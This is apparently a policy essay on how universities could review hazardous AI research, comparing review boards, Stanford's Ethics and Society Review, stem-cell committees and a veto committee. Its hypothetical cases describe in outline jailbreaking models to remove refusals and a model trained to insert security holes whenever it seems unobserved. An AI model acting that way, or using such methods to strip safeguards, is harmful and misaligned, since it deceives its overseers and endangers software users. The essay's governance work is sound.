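Critics think review boards already do too much. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Science Is the Thing* that boards have expanded far beyond their original purpose. When one of them asked Yale's board to approve a replacement brain scanner, a reviewer added advice about a type of scanner that wasn't in his request. Another wanted to test students who had been struck by lightning on a hiking trip and would be on campus only briefly, but the board never approved the study.

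These are frustrated researchers' own stories, so they do not show how often such things happen. The article's explanation for them is more worrying for anyone who wants boards to judge models. It cites an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which mock boards reviewed invented proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, reviewers kept flagging the same percentage, apparently by broadening their idea of what was unethical. The article also cites interviews by Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, who found that board members ignored the rule against counting long-term social harms.

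A board that reviewed models could expand its role in the same way. Almost any capable model could help someone do harm, so a reviewer who wanted to object could almost always find a reason. Morris and colleagues propose limiting reviews to three weeks and stopping boards from re-evaluating science that other experts have approved. They would also require a board to consult specialists when it doesn't know a field well enough to judge the risks.

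Tapscott (2025), in *"Beneficence" and Its Discontents*, draws on four ethical controversies in social and political science to argue that boards' authority over such research should be limited. Researchers in these fields disagree about what counts as a social harm or benefit, so a board's decision reflects its members' views and does not necessarily make the research more ethical. This objection applies well to a model built to change people's political opinions, but less to one that helps with poisoning, since everyone agrees that poisoning is harmful and the dispute is over how much the model helps.

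Reviewing models could also lead boards to neglect their existing work. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) quoted the HHS inspector general's conclusion that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise." More recently, Klitzman said in Undark magazine's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say* that university boards are often under great strain and short of money. If the same members had to review models without more staff, they would have less time for risky drug trials. This seems to be the most serious of the critics' objections, because patients in those trials have few other protectors.

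### Consultants, specialized medicine and quick screening

Supporters can reply that a board can call in consultants when it lacks expertise. Serpico, Rahimzadeh and colleagues surveyed US boards in *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts* (2022) and found that 55.4% of respondents' institutions used outside experts. Of those, 91.5% said the experts had improved the review overall, but 95% used them less than once a month. Only 18.4% of those invited answered, so boards in general may differ.

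Review boards have had federal permission to use consultants since 1966, according to a related paper by Serpico and colleagues. But board staff have to recognize that they need one, and most boards in the survey chose someone they already knew. At a small university, the only person who understands jailbroken models may be the applicant. Consultants could still work well for a few projects a year if the university recruited them in advance, including some from other institutions.

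Supporters also point out that boards already review highly specialized medicine. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 148 leaders of boards at medical schools and hospitals to test how well this works. Early trials resemble hazardous models in that reviewers must judge a risk before there is much evidence about it.

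In the survey, 91% of leaders rated their own board's analysis of risks and benefits in these trials as excellent or very good. Yet 38% did not consider their board "very prepared" to analyze the risks, and 42% did not consider it "very prepared" to assess the value of the knowledge, although none called their board unprepared. Only 8.2% relied heavily on outside experts. Because the leaders were judging their own boards, their ratings may be too generous.

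Boards also rely on the FDA when they review a new drug. In the survey, 91% took some assurance from the agency's clearance of a trial, although Baugh and colleagues point out that the FDA does not weigh a trial's risks against its benefits. Boards receive nothing comparable for a jailbroken model, so the comparison with medicine does not show that an ordinary board could judge Case A.

Review boards may become better prepared with practice. In the survey, boards that had reviewed no early trials in the past year averaged 11.4 on a 15-point scale of preparedness, while those that had reviewed ten or more averaged 13.6. It may instead be that better-prepared boards attract more trials. Either way, it would make sense to send all of a university's hazardous models to the same few people.

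The strongest reply is that most projects need only a quick look. Boards already sort their work this way. In Colorado Springs, 61% of reviews in fiscal 2025 were for exemptions and 27% used the faster procedure, while only 2% went to the full board. At the University of Minnesota, experienced staff made 902 exemption decisions in 2025 without a committee. These figures show that universities can screen many projects, but not that their staff would recognize a hazardous model.

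### A workload example

Suppose a university starts 300 machine learning projects a year, and 10 of them would produce a hazardous model. These figures are hypothetical.

A full review takes 12 hours of work. Two experts spend three hours each reading the plan, five people meet for an hour, and a staff member spends an hour on the paperwork. Reviewing every project would take 3,600 hours a year, about the work of two full-time employees.

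The university could instead have a trained staff member spend half an hour screening each project with a short form, which would take 150 hours. If 5% of projects then go to the experts, their 15 full reviews would take another 180 hours. The total is 330 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to review every project in full.

The screen will make mistakes. Say that the 15 projects include eight of the 10 hazardous ones and seven harmless ones. The table shows what happens if the screen is better or worse than that, assuming the experts recognize every hazardous project they see:

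| Arrangement | Hazardous projects sent to experts | Harmless projects sent to experts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review everything | 10 | 290 | 3,600 |
| Screen as described | 8 | 7 | 330 |
| Screen that misses half the hazardous projects | 5 | 7 | 294 |
| More cautious screen | 9 | 29 | 606 |
| Screen with many false alarms | 9 | 87 | 1,302 |

False alarms add many hours of review, but even the last screen takes little more than a third of the time needed to review everything. Missed cases reduce the workload because nobody spends 12 hours on them. A university that judged its screen only by speed would therefore rate it higher for missing hazardous models.

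Reviewing everything finds two more hazardous projects than the basic screen but takes 3,270 extra hours. The more cautious screen finds one of those two and takes 276 extra hours, which looks like a much better use of time unless a single missed model could be catastrophic.

Expertise matters more than the number of reviews. If ordinary board members did all 300 full reviews and recognized only half the hazardous models, they would find five. The basic screen followed by expert review would find eight in less than a tenth of the time.

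If the mock boards are a good guide, staff who are used to sending 15 projects a year to the experts might keep doing so in a year with only two hazardous ones. At least 13 of the 15 would then be false alarms. Written criteria should help, because staff could compare each project with them instead of with that year's other projects.

These totals leave out the time researchers spend on forms and corrections. Minnesota's board office receives 600 to 700 replies from researchers a month on top of their original submissions. AI tools might reduce this work, but the early ones were poor. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* (2026) cites a preliminary assessment of 42 AI tools for preparing board paperwork, only four of which had training specific to the task. Newer models may do much better, and a university could check by testing one on past projects that experts have already judged.

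The university might also want to check the 285 projects that the basic screen clears. If staff reviewed a random 30 of them for two hours each, they would have about a one in five chance of reviewing at least one of the two hazardous projects that the screen missed. They would probably do better to spend those 60 hours on the projects whose forms left them unsure.

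## How a separate review of hazardous models could work

If a university doubts that its review board can judge models, it could set up a separate panel. The panel would not have to work within the Common Rule's definitions, and the board could keep its time for studies involving patients and volunteers. Stanford University has run a review of this kind for some AI projects since 2020.

### The steps of Stanford's review

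Stanford's Ethics and Society Review grew out of an email about a rejected grant application. In the email, philosopher Debra Satz wrote that review boards look at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, turned her remark into a plan, as he recalled in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

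The founders needed some way to make researchers take part, so they tied the review to money. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed to hold back its grants until each project had finished the process, which Bernstein and colleagues describe:

1. Researchers file a statement of about a page with their grant proposal. They name the project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about each one.
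2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different discipline. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the researchers never see. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. The researchers receive the comments. Some can go ahead, while others must reply, and the discussion continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied.
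5. The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which keeps the final decision and releases the money.

The panel's exchange with the researchers takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* tells applicants that the panel aims to act as "a coach, not a reviewer". If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide.

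In the early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The founders responded by requiring a specific plan for each risk. One team, for example, wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. It acknowledged that oppressive employers could use the sensor to watch their staff, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After two exchanges with the panel, the team agreed to explain its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper on the project. This is a real commitment, but an employer could still leave the protections out.

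### First-year results and later figures

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which pay for early work on new ideas. It asked for at least one more round of review on all six large proposals and on ten of the seed grants (29%). It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The 58% figure is uncertain because the group was small, and Stanford University gives a range of 37% to 77%. Among researchers whose projects had passed without a further round, 37% would repeat the review only if they had to.

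Interviews with 16 of the researchers helped clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name a concrete change, and one of them was thinking of rebuilding a project about well-being in buildings to focus on privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their projects later. An engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they did not want the panel to embarrass them.

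The review has grown since then. In a submission to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the HAI projects, second only to bias, at 80%. The review is still running, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* required an ethics statement from all applicants for about 25 grants of up to $75,000.

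These figures show that researchers will tolerate the review and that many find it useful, but not that it has prevented any harm. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and the researchers who ignored the survey may have liked the review less. Research on conference ethics reviews has a similar gap. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that earlier studies had not examined whether those reviews change the research.

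Harm that a review prevents is very hard to measure, since it might have happened years later and far from Stanford. A more practical test would be whether researchers kept the commitments they made to the panel. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check projects each year through their grant reports. Under the 2026 call, which is for one-year grants, researchers are asked for a final report on findings, impact and publications, but the call does not mention those commitments.

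### Hazardous work that Stanford's review would miss

If Cases A and B took place at Stanford, the panel would probably never see them, because the National Science Foundation funds them, not HAI. The group in Case A might not need a new grant, because a doctoral student could jailbreak a large model in an afternoon with equipment the laboratory already has. Researchers can ask the panel for advice on projects that HAI doesn't fund, and The Stanford Daily reports that some have, but they are not required to.

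Timing is also a problem, because the panel reads a plan before the work starts. Suppose a team wins an HAI grant to study how chatbots explain medical advice. Eight months later, it finds by chance a short piece of text that disables the refusals of every model it tries. The original statement would not mention this, and the team could publish the text without talking to the panel again. Margaret Levi, another founder, said they were considering how to help researchers who discover new implications partway through a project.

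One team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realized that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the team had proposed. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more help, although they could have stopped after the first round.

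Both reviews could also overlook the risk of theft during a project. Stanford University tells applicants that the review board deals with risks to subjects during a study, while the panel deals with risks to society after the research is complete. Neither description covers a thief copying a jailbroken model in the second month. A panel member might well ask about the server's security anyway, but the instructions do not prompt applicants to discuss it.

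David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped found the review, called scale its biggest challenge. Reading 40 proposals is very different from reading 400 or 4,000. A panel that considered only hazardous models would have fewer full reviews to do if someone screened the projects first.

### Stem-cell oversight committees

Research on human embryonic stem cells had a similar gap in oversight two decades ago. Researchers obtain these cells by destroying very early embryos, which many people consider wrong. But experiments on cells already growing in a laboratory usually have no human subject, as long as the researchers cannot identify the donors. The federal government paid for little of this research and had no rules written specifically for it.

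National Academies' *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) recommended that every institution doing the work set up a special committee, whoever funded the research. The committee would sort projects into three groups:

- Researchers could generally experiment on existing anonymous cells in the laboratory after notifying the committee and completing any other required reviews.
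- They needed the committee's approval to create new cell lines, put the cells into animals or use cells whose donors they could readily identify.
- They should not, for the time being, do certain experiments at all, such as growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

The committee would include scientists, experts in ethics and law, and members of the public. It could share members with the review board but should not be a subcommittee of it, because its responsibilities would go beyond human subjects. It would also keep a register of the cell lines in use and the people working with them. The guidelines' drafters hesitated to recommend "another bureaucratic entity" but thought the special issues justified the burden.

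Universities could set up a separate review of hazardous models without a federal requirement. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out that no federal rule requires local oversight of human embryo research. Funding did help, though, because California's stem-cell agency, CIRM, made an oversight committee a condition of its grants. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* explains that the agency set standards for what the committees should achieve and gave them considerable freedom in how to meet those standards.

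The main objection came once the research was familiar. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, suggested in *Assessing ESCROs* (2013) that existing boards might take over the committees' daily work. He thought much of the research had become routine. The committees had been so successful, he argued, that they had nearly "worked themselves out of a job", a remark quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Should the government loosen ethical oversight of stem cell research?*

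Geoff Lomax of CIRM replied that the committees were still useful, and gave examples of them acting to ensure that research followed the agency's rules. In *CIRM Supporting a Remarkable Experiment in Research Ethics*, Lomax reports that two commentators from the University of California San Diego added that solving the old problems did not prepare anyone for new ones. Later research supports their point, since scientists have learned to build models of embryos from stem cells, and *When is stem cell-related research ethical?* lists these among the kinds of work that still need a specialized committee.

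Greely's objection is a better argument for moving routine work into the notification group than for abolishing the committee. The same should apply to AI. A jailbroken model that needs approval this year might need only a notice next year, once anyone can download an equally capable model.

The three groups would suit hazardous models well, but the boundaries between them are harder to draw. A biologist can count 14 days, but a university has no simple number for deciding that a model is too dangerous to build. It also matters whether the committee is separate from the review board. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* proposes committees based on the stem-cell ones to advise review boards on unfamiliar technology. Such advisers could help with Case C, the trial with students, but the board would have no reason to send them Case A.

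### A committee with a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, the March 2026 paper on institutional vetoes, proposes a committee with more power than Stanford's panel. The committee could stop a university from transferring or deploying AI research for purposes such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In the sample charter, it has eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any faculty member or outside community representative can start a case. The committee has 30 days to decide, and a veto takes five votes. It publishes its reasons and reconsiders each veto every year.

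The paper argues that ethics reviews produce many documents but give nobody the authority to say no. It illustrates this with a small mathematical model in which *n* organizations share responsibility and each has a probability *α* of coordinating with the others. The enforceable share of responsibility is then *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, or about 13% with the paper's default values of six organizations and a probability of 0.95. The model assumes that a veto raises this share to 100%, but a real committee could make mistakes, or the university's president could overrule it.

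Critics might worry most about political capture, because a government or a hostile administration could use the veto to suppress research that embarrasses it. The paper acknowledges this risk but argues that narrow triggers, a mixed membership, appeals and public decisions would make abuse harder, and that the alternative is no constraint at all. The first argument is more convincing, because a committee that can act only on dangers listed in advance has less room to punish an unpopular topic. The second is overstated, since export controls already block some transfers, as the paper itself describes.

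The veto would do little about Case A. It is meant to exempt research and publication, so the group could still build the jailbroken model and store it carelessly. The committee could stop the university from licensing the model to a surveillance company. It is less clear whether the committee could stop the group from posting the weights online, because that is both publication and distribution. The paper is inconsistent about the exemption, since its sample grant condition would require a committee to review research on autonomous systems before publication.

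### What a university would have to decide

A university could borrow from all three designs, but it would have to settle some practical questions first.

Researchers can say what they plan to do more reliably than they can judge whether it is dangerous. To decide which projects to review, a university could therefore use a short form that asks whether researchers will remove a model's safeguards, train a model to deceive people or pursue a harmful goal, or let any such model act outside a closed test. The university could attach the form to its computing accounts so that it also covers projects that need no new grant. Someone should also check the answers, as staff or outside experts did in the EU's previous research program, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

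A hazards panel would need a narrower mix of members than Stanford's early panel, which came from nine departments, including anthropology, history and medicine. It would need someone who has built similar models, a computer security specialist, a person from outside the university, and a virologist or other expert when a project calls for one. Colleagues may be reluctant to criticize each other, so Stanford does not tell researchers who wrote the first comments. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* reports that Oregon Health & Science University convened two extra committees for a study of gene editing in embryos and kept their members' names from the research team. This would be difficult at a small university where only two people understand the subject. The National Academies suggested that smaller institutions use the committees of larger ones.

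The panel should be able to set conditions on storage, access and testing, and to stop work that breaks them. Orders about what a paper may contain are more open to free speech objections, so the panel might be limited to giving advice there. It could also offer an option between secrecy and full release. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a scheme in which a committee of biosecurity experts decides which scientists may see hazardous data and code. The material is sorted into tiers, users sign agreements, and the scheme's managers can lift the restrictions when the danger fades.

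Some computational projects take only a few months, so the 30 days in the veto proposal would be a long wait for a decision. Stanford's one to two weeks is more reasonable. The university must also decide what happens if the panel is late. Automatic approval would let dangerous projects through whenever the panel was busy, while automatic refusal would block researchers' projects because of the panel's delay. The university can avoid both problems by passing late cases to the vice-president for research.

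Researchers should return to the reviewers if they switch to a more capable model, give it new tools, discover an unexpected ability or decide to release the weights. Regular reports would help too. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* describes a study of labor migration in Niger for which researchers set up a paid outside committee of five and scheduled a meeting every three months for a year. Before each meeting, the researchers reported any serious harm to participants and any new danger in the region. For most models, a paragraph every few months would be enough. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) recommends also reviewing research retrospectively, partly because some researchers treat initial approval as a formality.

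At Stanford, disputes go to the leaders of the institute that chose the project for funding, who may want it to succeed. The veto proposal has a separate appeals board with outside experts, which can reverse a decision for an error of fact or procedure. Any limits on copying the weights should stay in force during the appeal, because nobody can recall a copy.

### Cases A and B under an illustrative procedure

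The following procedure is hypothetical. Researchers who plan any of the activities on the trigger form send the university a one-page description. A staff member trained in machine learning replies within two working days. If the model would add little to what anyone can already download, and it cannot reach outside systems, the researchers register it, follow standard storage rules and start work. Otherwise, two panel members have ten working days to decide whether to approve the work, and the full panel meets only if they disagree or want to refuse.

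Suppose the two groups give these answers:

| Question | Case A: the jailbroken model | Case B: the deliberately misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone already download something equally dangerous? | Yes, several jailbroken versions of the same model | Not with this hidden goal |
| Is the method new? | No | Partly |
| What can the model reach while it runs? | Only the scoring software | A copy of a company's code, on a machine with internet access |
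| Who can copy the weights? | Four people in the group | Anyone who uses the laboratory's shared folder |
| What will the group release? | A paper and the test scores | A paper and the weights, so that others can try to detect the goal |

The staff member would probably let Case A register. The model adds little danger, and the group could start within two days.

Four months later, the group finds that 50 chosen examples are enough to remove the refusals of newer open-weight models on which every known method had failed. The group has to return to the panel because the examples are now more dangerous than the model. The panel would ask who has seen the examples, whether they work on other models and whether developers could defend against them. It would probably order the group to keep the examples in restricted storage. It might also advise the group to warn developers and to publish the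 finding before the examples. A warning would help only with future models, since developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Case B would go to two panel members. Suppose the group is training the model to put security holes in software whenever its input suggests that nobody is checking. The reviewers would first ask whether a smaller model could answer the same research question. They would also worry that a student might find the model in the shared folder and use it for real work by mistake, since it writes good code most of the time.

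The reviewers would probably approve the project with conditions. The research group would disconnect the test machine from the internet, move the weights out of the shared folder and put a warning in the file names. Instead of posting the weights, it could share them with named laboratories that agree to similar precautions. It would report back after six months and then delete the weights or explain why it still needed them.

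The group might object that the test is not realistic enough and ask to let the model submit code to a real open-source project. The panel should refuse, because that experiment would repeat the main mistake of the University of Minnesota's Linux study. The volunteers who reviewed the code would also arguably be human subjects, so the review board would have to examine the experiment too.

### How the procedure could fail

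Researchers would interpret a vague reporting rule inconsistently. If the university asked them to report "any model that could cause serious harm", cautious researchers would report every capable model and confident ones would report nothing. Questions about specific activities, such as whether a project removes a model's refusals, would work better but could still miss risky projects and catch harmless ones. A group that removes refusals might call its work "robustness testing" and answer no, while another might have to file a form because it taught a medical chatbot to discuss anatomy more frankly.

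Publishing short, anonymous summaries of past decisions would help researchers understand which projects are likely to be allowed. Universities could also compare their decisions, so that one does not refuse a project that another would simply register. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* recommends that stem-cell committees formally exchange their decision criteria for a similar reason.

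The panel could also become a rubber stamp. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, perhaps because it coached researchers well or because its members found it awkward to refuse colleagues. The published results don't show which. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* warns that institutions can treat a written record of their concerns as a substitute for changing a decision. A university could test its panel by occasionally submitting an invented project with an obvious hazard, and could send someone to check that research groups have set up their servers as promised.

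The hardest failure to prevent is researchers moving the work elsewhere. A professor could build the model at a startup, or a student could rent computing time with a credit card. The Genetic Literacy Project, a critic of the stem-cell rules, claimed that compliance costs had encouraged researchers to go abroad, but it gave no figures. Moving a model would be much easier than moving stem-cell research, because a model needs no laboratory and fits on a portable drive.

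A university can write its policy to cover employees' research wherever they do it, but it would rarely find out about a violation. It might do better to offer registered projects secure storage, free computing time and a letter to show to conferences. Most researchers would then have little reason to avoid a two-day wait for review. Funders could help by setting the same condition at every university. These measures would not stop someone determined to build a dangerous model in private.
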